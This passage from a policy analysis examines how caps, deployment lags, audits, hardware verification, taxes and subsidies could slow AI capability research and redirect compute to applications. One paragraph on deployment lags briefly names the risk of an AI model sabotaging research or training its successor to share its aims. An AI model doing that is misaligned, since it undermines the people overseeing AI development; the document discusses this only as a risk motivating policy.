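Limits on American companies could let Chinese ones overtake them. The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy. They copy American algorithms and train their models on American models' answers, a practice called *distillation*.

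Parrack argues that the American lead in models matters less than the lead in chips, which is about nine to one nationally. The leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If both labs now use 60 percent of their compute for research, capping the American lab at 15 percent would leave it with slightly fewer research chips than the Chinese lab. Its research would then be about 7 to 10 percent slower, so its lead would shrink by roughly a month a year. Under the August quota, with 10 percent of its compute effectively helping capabilities, its research would be about a quarter to a third slower, and a lead of four to eight months would last one to three years.

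The comparison assumes that China doesn't combine its labs' compute and that export controls keep limiting its supply of chips. Parrack treats the failure of either assumption as a serious objection. A large inference minimum could also help Chinese developers a little, because companies under pressure to sell more access would have less reason to turn away customers who might be distilling their models.

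The freed chips would have strategic value too. In Parrack's example, China puts half its compute into research and the United States matches that amount. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, China has half a unit left to deploy AI across its economy and armed forces, and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack adds that slower research would give American labs time to improve their security, which matters because a lead is worth little if another country can steal the models.

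### Whether a deployment lag would work better

A deployment lag limits which models may do research, not how many chips they may use. The August version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Wang (2026) proposes a wait of 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90, in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A company would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model, and use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The proposal would let training continue, partly because banning it would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

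Lags have some advantages over caps. The public could get a new model before the company's researchers did, which reduces the danger of one company secretly using far stronger AI than anyone else. A lag also delays when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate should expect to lose little from a lag, because an old model is nearly as useful as a new one if progress is slow.

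In Gan's formula for research speed, a compute cap slows research more at the start, while a lag slows it more once AI has begun to accelerate research. The effect of a lag depends on how fast φ, the research productivity of the model in use, is rising. If φ rises by 20 percent over nine months, a nine-month lag at first slows research by about a sixth. If φ rises tenfold in that time, the lag cuts research to a tenth of its speed. Cutting research compute to a quarter halves the speed in both cases if speed scales with the square root of compute.

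Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute. He mostly discusses blocking deployment as part of a system in which assessors judge whether a model is safe. Lifland and Dean (2026) reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. They would ideally combine caps and lags, as SB 27 does, but think the difference between them is small enough that advocates should push for whichever is politically easier.

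Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises the kind of system Hubinger has in mind. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them for approval. A fixed lag avoids this difficulty because companies only have to wait before using a model, but a dangerous model could still go into use when the lag ended.

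The choice matters more to customers waiting for chips than Lifland and Dean's close verdict suggests, because a lag by itself frees hardly any compute. A company that had to use older models for research could keep all its research chips, and might even add some to make up for its weaker AI assistants. A government that wanted more inference or more applications would also need a cap, a minimum or some other incentive. A lag also wouldn't remove the need to check how a company uses its compute because, as Lifland points out, the company could break the rule by running a restricted model on chips the auditors don't know about.

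## How could an auditor tell applied development from capability research?

From the outside, training a medical system can look much like training a stronger general model. A company under a compute cap has an incentive to describe its capability research as applied development. An auditor would therefore need a definition of applied development that still works when companies relabel their projects, and records that companies can't easily falsify.

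### Counting everything, then making exceptions

Westover and Sheffield offered one such definition in November 2026. They wanted a definition under which a large cut in compute for capability research would substantially slow AI progress. They also wanted it to be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagreed about how much the project helped capabilities.

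A rule that counted all of an AI company's work as capability research would meet these aims. Westover and Sheffield start from that rule but make exceptions, including for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They think the exceptions may be worth the added complexity because companies could use their remaining compute to improve safety, and outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. The case for product development is less direct than for safety research. Customers usually reach a model through a product, so a company that couldn't develop products would have less to offer them.

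The scheme could work without the exception for products. If auditors find the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping that exception, the one for safety, or both. Without the product exception, a cap that freed chips for new applications would also limit the AI company's own work on those applications.

The definition is deliberately broad because Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless project as capability research (a false positive) than miss one that speeds up AI progress (a false negative). A company that discovers a false negative can move more and more research into the overlooked category. A project that is wrongly counted can still go ahead, but it must compete for compute under the cap.

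That competition could displace applications. In the earlier example, cutting research from 60 to 20 percent of compute made the last research chip about 1.7 times as valuable to the company. If an auditor wrongly counted a medical project as research, the project would have to be worth at least that much per chip to keep its chips.

A small allowance could prevent much of this harm. Westover and Sheffield don't think it matters how the definition classifies activities that use very little compute, and applications like AlphaFold have used very little. Suppose a rule exempted applied projects up to a total of 0.1 percent of a company's compute. For a company the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would be about 1,740 H100-equivalents, or 15 million chip-hours a year. This would be enough for about 72 projects a year, each using a hundred times as much compute as AlphaFold's final training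 run. If the company cheated and spent the whole allowance on capability research, a 15 percent cap would in effect become 15.1 percent.

### Three cases

Dean and Larsen define capability research by its effects, including any compute that makes AI more capable, even if the same work also improves safety. Taken literally, this would cover much applied development. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how techniques developed while building systems around existing models can improve later models. One example is prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions to a model. CSET sees this as a reason to support work outside the top research groups, but it also means an auditor can't assume a product team's discoveries will improve only that product.

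Dean and Larsen allow some spillover. They exclude research with minimal effects on capabilities, and they think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use the excluded compute for large capability gains. An auditor could therefore ask what the company can reuse from a project, such as its trained model, data, practice tasks or code.

A model that only predicts protein structures, such as AlphaFold, is the easiest case. It can't write software or choose an AI experiment, however accurate it becomes. The company might reuse an idea from the model's design in general AI research, but AlphaFold borrowed a central technique, called attention, from language models. An auditor could classify the project as applied development by checking its inputs, outputs and size. The company would need a good explanation if a similar project used tens of thousands of times as much compute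 as AlphaFold's final training run.

A coding agent tuned for one customer is much harder to classify. Suppose a bank pays an AI company to train an agent on the bank's old software. The agent may learn little of use elsewhere, or it may become better at programming in general. The Institute for Progress notes that models of automated AI research usually require two abilities, software engineering and "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth trying. Better programming would therefore help with much of the research the cap is meant to limit.

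The auditor could count the bank's project as applied development if the bank alone used the tuned agent and the company kept the data, practice tasks and training code out of its other models. If the company's researchers used the agent, or the company trained its next general model on the same practice tasks, the project would be capability research. Some knowledge would still carry over, because engineers would remember what worked. An auditor who would rather mislabel applied work than miss research would count the project as research unless the company could show that it had kept the results separate.

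An agent that can do most office work on a computer isn't narrow, so training it is capability research, even if thousands of customers have already ordered it. Once the agent is finished, running it for customers is external inference, and running it for the company's researchers is internal inference. An auditor therefore has to classify each use of compute separately.

### How inference can feed research

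Dean and Larsen count compute that serves customers towards capability research if the company trains on the conversations. They do so even if the company paraphrases the conversations first, since rewording doesn't remove what a new model can learn from them.

A company can also use inference to produce training data. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes this use from answering customers' requests. The company gives a model extra computing time to work on a problem, then uses the better answers to train a model that needs less time to produce them. Ord describes repeating this process with each improved model as a possible form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI. He also cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of its o1 model to generate training data for o3.

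A chip running a finished model may do almost the same calculations whether a customer reads the answer or another model is trained on it. The auditor therefore needs to know where the answer went, not just that the chip ran a finished model.

The company can also get the results of AI research that its customers do. Lifland says auditors would need to check for that, and for research that the company does with a rival's models. Customers could do a lot of this research. In Dean and Larsen's example, they have 51 percent of the compute after the reallocation. If they used a tenth of that for AI research, they would be using about a quarter as much compute as the company's own remaining capability research. Many independent customers would probably make less progress with that compute than one company could, because they wouldn't share all their results.

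Extra inference can also improve a model's performance without new training. According to figures Ord cites from a 2023 Epoch AI analysis, ten times more inference on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more compute in pre-training, the stage when a model first learns from a large body of data. The gains often level off after inference has grown a few hundred or a few thousand times. These figures predate today's reasoning models, so they are only a rough guide.

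If the same relationship holds for smaller increases, giving customers 2.7 times as much inference could improve their answers as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 1.6 to 2.7. But customers would get that improvement only if they spent all the extra inference on their existing tasks rather than on additional ones. Ord points out that using a hundred times more compute per task leaves enough capacity for only one percent as many tasks.

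Longer thinking also weakens rules based on the size of a training run, such as SB 27's exemption for smaller models. On Ord's figures, a model trained with just under the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might perform like one trained with three to ten times as much compute if it used ten times as much inference on each task. The gain would probably be largest in maths and programming, where answers are easier to check, so such a model could be especially useful for AI research.

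A cap on capability research doesn't need to cover everything that improves a model's answers. If a hospital pays for a model to think longer about a diagnosis, the hospital benefits, but the company's next model doesn't necessarily improve. Auditors could focus on the ways customer use helps the company improve its models, such as by producing training data or research that the company buys.

### From a chip's log to a public report

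Dean and Larsen designed VCAD, their system of audited compute reports, to trace each job from the chip that ran it to a published total. The company would first log the chip type, chip-hours and time of every job. For research, the log would also list the person responsible, the code and the datasets. For inference, it would list the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the output was later used for training.

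The log would also link jobs to one another. If an engineer asked an AI agent to improve a program and the agent started 40 experiments, the auditor could trace all 40 back to the engineer's request. Without those links, the experiments might look like unrelated small jobs.

The company would keep a transcript of what the model received and wrote, except for customers with a *zero data retention* agreement, whose conversations it doesn't store. An auditor could see how much compute these customers used but couldn't read their requests. Such agreements protect private data, such as a hospital's patient records, but also make it harder to check whether a customer is doing AI research.

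Next, AI systems and human reviewers would classify the jobs. Reviewers would have to spend much of their time on cases like the bank's coding agent, because a dataset or job name would rarely be enough to classify them. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle. Idle chips use far less electricity than working ones, so an auditor could check the estimate against the data center's power readings.

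The company must then convert different chips into a common unit. Suppose it uses 100 new chips for research and 900 old ones to serve customers. If each new chip counts as two old ones, research takes 18 percent of the compute. If each counts as four, research takes 31 percent. A company that could choose the conversion rate after assigning its chips could easily lower the research share it reports.

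No single conversion rate is right for every job. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* explains that the same chips can deliver very different amounts of useful computing, depending on their network and software. Dean and Larsen would publish the conversion rates with each report. A regulator could go further by fixing the rates in advance or requiring a company to meet the cap under two different measures.

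Each report, issued perhaps every two weeks, would give the company's overall split of compute and explain how the company and its auditor arrived at it, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also briefly describe about 30 projects outside capability research. Dean and Larsen propose choosing these at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

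With 30 independent draws, a disguised project that used 10 percent of the compute in this group would have a 96 percent chance of appearing in any one report. A project that used 1 percent would have a 26 percent chance, but it would almost certainly appear at least once in a year of reports. Readers would still have to recognise the disguise. If they did so one time in ten, they would have about a 54 percent chance of exposing the smaller project within a year. Splitting the project into pieces wouldn't lower the chance that at least one piece appeared, but each description might reveal less.

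At first, companies could publish the reports as part of the safety frameworks they already publish under California's SB 53. Dean and Larsen want to move the reports as soon as possible to a channel with more serious penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures. They expect this would encourage companies to check themselves, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

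An independent auditor would then verify the report. As Lifland explains, the auditor has to check that the visible chips did what the company claims and that the company has no hidden chips doing research. The auditor could compare the report with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use, but would also need to ask about research that the company pays others to do.

### What a 6 percent error would mean

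Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to enforce a slowdown, because a binding cap would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is a forecast for a proposed system, and it assumes that the measures work well against companies trying to defeat them. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly because they considered the situation urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

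The effect of such an error depends on what the 6 percent is a percentage of. If it means 6 percent of the compute reported as research, a company with a 15 percent cap could really be using 15.9 percent. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, the company could be using 21 percent.

The table uses the earlier estimates to show how much a cap would slow progress under each reading. It assumes a company that starts with 60 percent of its compute in research and whose total compute isn't growing.

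| Cap on capability research | Slowdown with no error | Research use is 6% higher than reported | Research use is 6 points higher than reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.9 times | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 6.6 times | 3.7 times |

An error of six percentage points would more than double the research compute under a 5 percent cap and remove much of the intended slowdown. A regulator with a tight cap would therefore need better auditing than one with a loose cap, or would have to set the legal limit below its target.

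Two honest auditors could disagree without either making an error. If 10 percent of a company's compute went to projects like the bank's coding agent, their research totals could differ by ten percentage points even if both worked from the same accurate log. They would need a rule about what the company may reuse, or a decision to count all such projects as research, because more precise measurement wouldn't resolve the difference.

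Companies could also get around the cap without lying outright, for example by moving work to an outside supplier. Dean and Larsen therefore want the reports to state explicitly that the company is neither buying outside research to avoid the limit nor placing capability research in another category. An executive who signed such a statement would find it harder to call a violation a misunderstanding.

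### Auditors, whistleblowers and hardware

An auditor who works inside the company can ask why a project exists, which a meter can't measure. If each of the 30 projects in a fortnightly report took two days to examine, the 60 days of work would occupy six full-time auditors at each company. They would need access to code and staff, which could expose trade secrets. If they read customers' transcripts, they could also see private information. Giving them only a random sample, with names removed, would reduce that risk.

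Whistleblower protection is less intrusive because it gives outsiders no standing access. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to include it in a law on automated AI research. An employee might know that a supposed medical project was really improving the company's general model, even if the project's records looked convincing. But protection helps only when somebody knows about the violation and is willing to report it. If AI agents do more of the research, fewer people may be able to notice violations.

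Simple physical checks could also begin early. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the amount and allocation of compute as verifiable now or in the near future. Inspectors could count chips and compare their electricity use with the company's log without reading any conversations. These checks are good for finding missing chips or chips falsely reported as idle, but they can't show whether a project is applied development.

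More advanced hardware checks would show what the chips are doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, devices that would copy data travelling to and from the company's AI servers. A secure computing environment would examine the copies and release only a report in a format both sides had agreed on. Separate equipment would repeat some of the calculations to see whether the results matched. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing its data, might eventually replace the repeated calculations, but they aren't yet practical for this.

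An auditor could rerun a random sample of the jobs in a company's log and compare the results. If one logged job in a hundred were false, rerunning 300 would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false job. However, matching results would show only that the company had run the code it declared. That code might still belong to a general research project labeled as medical.

Machine malfunctions can also cause mismatches. If a company ran a million jobs in two weeks and one in 10,000 malfunctioned this way, inspectors would have 100 false alarms to investigate. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that a cheater could blame a real violation on a malfunction, while an inspector who treated every technical fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Both sides would first need to test the system and agree on what further information the company must reveal after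 an alarm.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a field that is still developing basic tools and pilot systems. One of the field's goals is to prove that a group of chips is running only inference, not training. That would help enforce a ban on large training runs, but it wouldn't be enough to enforce a cap on capability research, because research agents and the practice attempts used in training also run on inference.

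The Institute for Progress proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led by CAISI together with industry, to build and deploy better tools. The consortium would arrange hardware on which government, companies and nonprofits could test their methods, run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data center. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would support further work. These are only recommendations, so the results might not be ready for a law that took effect in 2027.

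| Check | Readiness | Intrusiveness | Privacy | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside companies | Could begin once logs exist | High | They may see trade secrets and customer data | Chips and outside research missing from the records |
| Whistleblower protection | Needs a law and a safe way to report | Low | Reports may contain secrets, but access is limited | Violations that few people know about |
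| Chip counts and power readings | Mostly uses existing tools | Moderate | Little exposure of code or conversations | The purpose of a job |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Early prototypes and pilots | High, with equipment inside data centers | Could be strong if the secure environment works | The purpose of a job, and violations that look like malfunctions |

### What would be enough for a domestic rule

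Much of the hardware work addresses agreements between countries that don't trust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) explains that such agreements may be politically possible only if each country can tell whether the others are complying. An American inspector can't expect to question Chinese engineers freely or examine every contract in a Chinese data center, so technical evidence would have to replace some of that access.

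A US regulator with the right legal powers could demand records from an American company, question its staff and penalise false statements, so it could enforce a broad domestic cap without waiting for network taps or zero-knowledge proofs. Detailed logs, auditors inside the companies, whistleblower protection, and checks of chip purchases and electricity use should be enough to start with, if the cap leaves room for measurement errors.

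SB 27 doesn't yet provide all of this. Data Governance Signal reports that large developers would have to publish monthly figures on how they divide compute among risk reduction, research and customers. But Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own during the 18 months before independent verification became compulsory. Until then, the state would rely mainly on the companies' own reports and on employees willing to challenge them.

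Even good domestic auditing would struggle to verify a small compute minimum for applied development. If a company had to devote 2 percent of its compute to applications, an error of six percentage points would be three times the requirement. The auditor could instead inspect individual projects and check whether each produced a result such as a working medical tool or a better weather forecast. That would be slower than checking one percentage, but the results would be more useful evidence than the company's description of its compute.

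## Could taxes, subsidies and public purchasing move compute instead?

The government could tax research compute or pay for the work it wants more of. Each company would still decide how much compute to use for research, but the most profitable uses would change. The table lists six instruments.

| Instrument | How it works | What it favours | Who loses if a project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on research compute | A company pays for each chip-hour of capability research | Whatever else pays best, usually inference | The company |
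| Tax credit for applied development | A company subtracts part of a project's cost from its tax bill | Applications | The company and the government |
| Compute voucher | A hospital, university or start-up gets credit to spend on chips or model access | Inference if it buys answers, applications if it buys chip time for development | Mostly the government |
| Public purchase of inference | An agency pays to run existing models | Inference | The government |
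| Advance commitment | The government promises to buy an application if it passes a stated test | Applications, then the inference to run them | The developer |
| Prize | The government or a donor pays the team that meets a stated goal | Applications, but not their later use | The developer |

### How large would a tax have to be?

Suppose a company can earn $3 by using an H100 to serve customers for an hour, but expects an hour of research on the same chip to add $5 to its future profits. A tax on research, a subsidy for serving customers, or a combination of the two would lead the company to switch to serving customers if the total exceeded $2 an hour.

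Moving a large block of chips takes more, because a company gives up its least valuable research first. Take a company the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, half of them doing research and half serving customers. If it chose that split freely, the last hour is worth the same in both uses. Suppose that value is the October rental price of $2.74, and that both uses have square-root returns, as in the earlier examples. Cutting research to 20 percent of compute would change the two values to:

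- last hour of research: $2.74 × √(50/20) = $4.33
- last hour serving customers: $2.74 × √(50/80) = $2.17

The tax has to cover the difference, also about $2.17 an hour. A subsidy of the same size would move the same chips but affect the federal budget very differently.

| Way of cutting research from 50 to 20 percent | Amount per chip-hour | Effect on the budget per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on research | $2.17 | Raises $6.6 billion |
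| Subsidy for the extra inference only | $2.17 | Costs $9.9 billion |
| Subsidy for all the company's inference | $2.17 | Costs $26.4 billion |
| Public purchase of inference | $4.33 | Costs $39.6 billion |

Public purchasing costs the most because the government would bid against both research and other customers. In this example, both respond to price in the same way, so half of the compute the government buys would come from each. To reduce research's share by 30 percentage points, the government would have to buy 60 percent of the company's compute, which would also reduce other customers' share from 50 percent to 20 percent.

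Paying only for extra inference looks much cheaper, but officials would need to know how much inference the company would have sold without the subsidy. If they used last year's sales as the baseline for a company whose compute grows fourfold a year, the subsidy would mostly pay for growth that would have happened anyway. The company could also spend the subsidy on more research chips.

The tax would have to be far larger to sway a company that expects research to give it a decisive lead. Suppose the company believes that a lasting lead is worth $1 trillion, and that keeping the 30 points of compute in research for a year would raise its chance of getting that lead by ten percentage points. That adds $100 billion to the value of about 4.6 billion chip-hours, or $22 an hour. The tax would then have to be about $24, nearly nine times the rental price. If the lead were worth $10 trillion, the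 tax would have to exceed $220. If the lead were worth $1 trillion but the chips raised the chance by only one point, a tax of a little over $4 would be enough. The tax needed depends on what executives privately believe, and they would have a strong incentive to mislead tax officials.

A smaller tax might work for two reasons. If every rival paid it, each company could expect the others to slow down too and would have less reason to race. Companies would also have to pay the tax in cash, long before they won anything. Keeping half its compute in research at $24 an hour would cost the company in the example $183 billion a year, more than two and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and investors might refuse to cover that. But a company like Google, with large profits from other businesses, could keep paying longer than an independent lab, so the tax might leave the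 richest companies in the lead.

### Paying for inference and applications

Vouchers don't increase the supply of chips, so in a shortage a hospital with a voucher gets compute that another customer or a research team would have used. The government may want this, since a voucher can let a county health department outbid a law firm. But vouchers are a poor way to shrink research, for the same reason that public purchasing is. They can also pay for AI research outside the big companies, so a programme meant for applications would have to restrict their use.

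Developers capture only part of the value of an application, and tax credits can make up for this. If a company captures 38 percent of the value, as in the earlier two-period model, a credit for 62 percent of the rental cost of each development chip would lead it to choose the best split. If companies capture as little as Nordhaus estimated, the credit would have to cover almost the whole rental cost.

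A tax credit for chips alone would hardly matter to a project like AlphaFold, because at 62 percent it would be worth about $3,600 on the final training run. To make a difference, the credit would also have to cover salaries, data and trials. A start-up with no taxable profit would get nothing from it unless the government paid the credit in cash.

With an advance commitment, the government pays only if a product works, but it has to promise a large sum. Suppose that developing and testing a diagnostic tool costs $20 million at the start, takes five years and has a one-in-four chance of success. A developer that needs a 10 percent annual return would want a profit of about $129 million if the tool works. Of that, $80 million compensates for the risk of failure and the rest for the five-year wait. A $20 million grant would be smaller, but the government would lose it three times out of four.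 The Institute for Progress recommends advance purchase commitments for broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that would work against many viruses. AI tools are harder to price in advance, because the cost of running them may fall by a large factor before they are ready. A contract could pay a fixed amount for each tool that passes its test and leave the price of running it to be set later.

Prizes suit problems where officials can define success but don't know who is likely to achieve it. The Institute for Progress describes the ZPrize competitions, in which industry funders paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speeds rose between 2.3 and 11.3 times, and one category improved 150-fold. Speed is easy to measure, but a prize for improving patient care would need a trial to find the winner. Teams also have to pay for their chips before they win, so the institute's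 proposed grand challenge on verification would give finalists budgets and access to hardware. A government could do the same for applications by giving vouchers to the best entrants and a prize to whoever succeeded.

### What the government already pays for

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the closest thing the United States has to a national voucher scheme. It connects researchers and teachers with computing, data and AI models, many of them supplied by companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) counts more than 25 private partners. The pilot began in January 2024, and *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center that will turn the pilot into a lasting programme.

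The $35 million award covers operations and coordination, not research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if it could be spent on computing power, it would rent the 520,000 chips freed by a deep cut at OpenAI for only about a day. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the foundation has also started a separate $100 million programme, which will initially support ten regional computing hubs. NAIRR could still be useful if a limit on research took effect, because researchers can already request computing power through it and companies can already supply it.

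Much more money goes to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It started at the Department of Energy and now involves more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The commitments total more than $5 billion, including $380 million from the National Science Foundation for 20 automated laboratory sites and more than $1.3 billion that the Department of War plans for fiscal 2027, according to GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. Even if all $5 billion went to renting the freed chips, it would last less than five months.

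Genesis mostly supports applications. By October it had selected 297 projects, including 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will build a computer replica of an experimental fusion machine. Another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that models trained on it can help engineer crops. The larger awards average about $13 million, enough to rent the compute for about 2,300 final training runs the size of AlphaFold's, so projects need not spend much of the money on compute.

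Companies have promised Genesis some of the compute. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including expertise and direct funding as well as compute. Google Cloud (2026) committed $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, which work much like vouchers. In return, partners get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* argues that these deals should help public scientists use private resources, rather than simply pass public money and data to industry. It also argues that 26 challenges are too many, since the Manhattan Project had one goal.

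Congress may not fund everything the administration wants. The 2027 budget request included $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum technology, which would support Genesis and build new supercomputers. The House spending bill gave that office nothing but gave the existing Office of Science $1.39 billion more than the request, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The Senate was still considering the matter in mid-2026.

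### Proposals for markets, contracts and free access

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed improving the market for compute instead of subsidising it. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that buyers of large amounts of compute must often sign long contracts with big cloud companies, which few academics and start-ups can afford. It recommends that agencies work with industry to develop spot markets, where people buy compute for immediate use, and forward markets, where they agree on a price now for delivery later. It doesn't set a budget for this.

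A forward market would help with freed chips in particular. A company could sell next year's capacity at a fixed price instead of by the week, and a hospital could then build a service on it. The market would be neutral between inference and development, because each buyer would decide how to use the chips. But a start-up doing AI research could also buy capacity unless the rules excluded it.

CAISI could also pay AI companies directly. The Institute for Progress wants it to sign contracts that support safety and security work, including compute subsidies for the companies' alignment teams, which try to make models behave as intended. CAISI's entire proposed budget of $84 million would rent about 3,500 H100s for a year at October prices. A company might accept the subsidy and cut its own safety spending by the same amount, so a contract would need to require the company to contribute a minimum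 amount.

The most developed plan for giving away inference is IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025). Hospitals, power grids and banks depend on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Patchlight would pay for AI to find and repair flaws in that software and for tools to help the people who install the repairs. Its direct cost is $2.4 billion over three years, with $1.4 billion for securing open-source code and $1 billion for building tools. AI companies would also provide at least $1 billion a year of free or cheap access for five years, and the government might offer faster approval of data centers in return. The $1 billion is based on the prices the companies charge. At a 40 percent margin, providing that access would cost them about $600 million a year.

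Patchlight was still a proposal when the Institute for Progress recommended it again in August 2026, but companies had begun smaller versions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives software maintainers free access to AI security tools, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. OpenAI backs a similar effort with the security firm Trail of Bits. In its first week, the team found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). The firm cleared dozens of engineers' schedules for this work because maintainers were already struggling to separate real flaws from false alarms.

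Free compute without those engineers could make the maintainers' problem worse. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that early access to strong models gives defenders a head start, which they will waste unless someone sorts the findings and distributes the fixes. IFP reports that hospitals take 491 days on average to apply critical security updates to their equipment. Patchlight's plan to pay for labor and installation tools is therefore at least as important as its free inference.

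### A tax on deployment

All of these programmes assume that more use of AI is good. But in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Felipe Calero proposes restricting research compute to reduce catastrophic risks and preparing a tax on deployment in case AI causes mass unemployment. He argues that a tax on inference would control the speed of displacement more directly than a limit on research, because jobs disappear when employers use AI rather than when a lab trains it.

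The tax rate would rise with a model's capability. Calero suggests that weaker systems may mostly help people do their jobs, while stronger ones are more likely to replace them. A flat tax would discourage both. If the evidence showed that job losses followed the total amount of AI use rather than the models' capability, he would make the tax flat. If it showed that AI didn't replace workers on a large scale, there would be no tax.

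His concern applies to freed compute because, if research chips moved to customers, employers could use some of the extra inference to replace staff. A deployment tax would also weaken the effect of the research tax. In the worked example, if customer inference were taxed at $1 an hour, the research tax would have to rise from $2.17 to $3.17 to keep research at 20 percent.

Supporters of faster diffusion reply that a tax would delay the benefits along with the job losses. The Institute for Progress favours faster diffusion in its policy criteria and sees great value in wider use, including for defence against cyberattacks. According to the AGORA text, the Action Plan describes slow adoption as the main bottleneck, especially in large organisations and fields such as healthcare. The plan proposes retraining and better data on AI's effects for workers who lose their jobs, instead of a tax.

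The claim about slow adoption is weaker now than when the plan appeared, because demand for inference has grown so fast. Hospitals may still be slow to adopt AI while software companies move very fast. Calero also accepts part of the case for diffusion. He opposes a ban on new data centers partly because using weaker AI brings economic benefits and lets institutions practise adapting to it.

A deployment tax may not delay the adoption of AI for long. Roodman estimates that costs fall 13-fold each year. At that rate, a tax that doubled the price of a task would delay its adoption by only about three months, and a one-year delay would require a price 13 times as high. Well before the price rose that far, customers could avoid the tax by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines. The Institute for Progress estimates that these models trail the frontier by around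 eight months, so a tax that didn't cover them could hardly delay access to a given capability for longer than that. Calero recognises this problem and also notes that officials have no simple way to measure which systems are most capable. Helping displaced workers looks like a better first response than taxing a hospital's use of AI.

### Prices compared with quotas

Economists have long compared taxes and quotas for pollution, and the main trade-off is the same here. A cap makes the amount of research certain but leaves the cost to the company uncertain, while a tax does the reverse. In the worked example, a $2.17 tax cuts research to 20 percent of compute only if officials have correctly estimated what research is worth to the company. If it is worth twice their estimate, the company will pay the tax and spend 57 percent of its compute on research. If it is worth half their estimate, the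 tax will cut research to about 5 percent. A 20 percent cap would keep research at 20 percent in the first case and cost the company nothing in the second, because the company would choose 20 percent even without a tax or cap.

Calero therefore prefers caps where harm might jump suddenly past some point, as with a loss of control over AI, and taxes where it grows gradually. He would combine the two, with a hard cap on a company's research compute and a tax that rises steeply as the company approaches it. Small developers would pay nothing. A company could earn a higher cap by showing regulators that it could manage the faster progress safely. He likes that a tax restricts companies less as research becomes more valuable, because less pressure builds up, but admits that the tax then also does less to slow research.

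Companies could also trade allowances for research compute, as power companies trade permits for carbon emissions. The allowances would then go to the companies that valued them most. Calero objects that a calculation at a frontier company may be much more dangerous than one at a start-up, while a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted. The highest bidder might well be the company closest to full automation.

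None of these options removes the need for audits. In the worked example, a company would gain about $2.17 by misreporting an hour of research as customer service, whether it faced the tax or the equivalent cap. Tax credits also give companies a reason to label general research as applied development. Prizes and advance commitments require less inspection of a company's compute because officials can test the finished product.

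The cost to taxpayers also differs. A cap needs little public money beyond enforcement, and a research tax raises money, while a subsidy large enough to move half a million chips could cost more than all the Genesis commitments combined. Smaller payments make more sense once a cap has freed the chips, because the government then has to outbid only other customers, not companies that want the chips for high-risk research. It can spend its money on the few uses that the market neglects.

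Every option would attract lobbying. Under a cap, lobbyists would argue over a single percentage and its exemptions. Credits would give each industry a reason to ask for its own definition of applied development, and companies that came to depend on a subsidy would fight to keep it. Companies that donate compute might expect favours in return. Federal prize law, which the Institute for Progress quotes, forbids agencies from giving donors special consideration, and a voucher programme that relied on donated chips could adopt the same rule.

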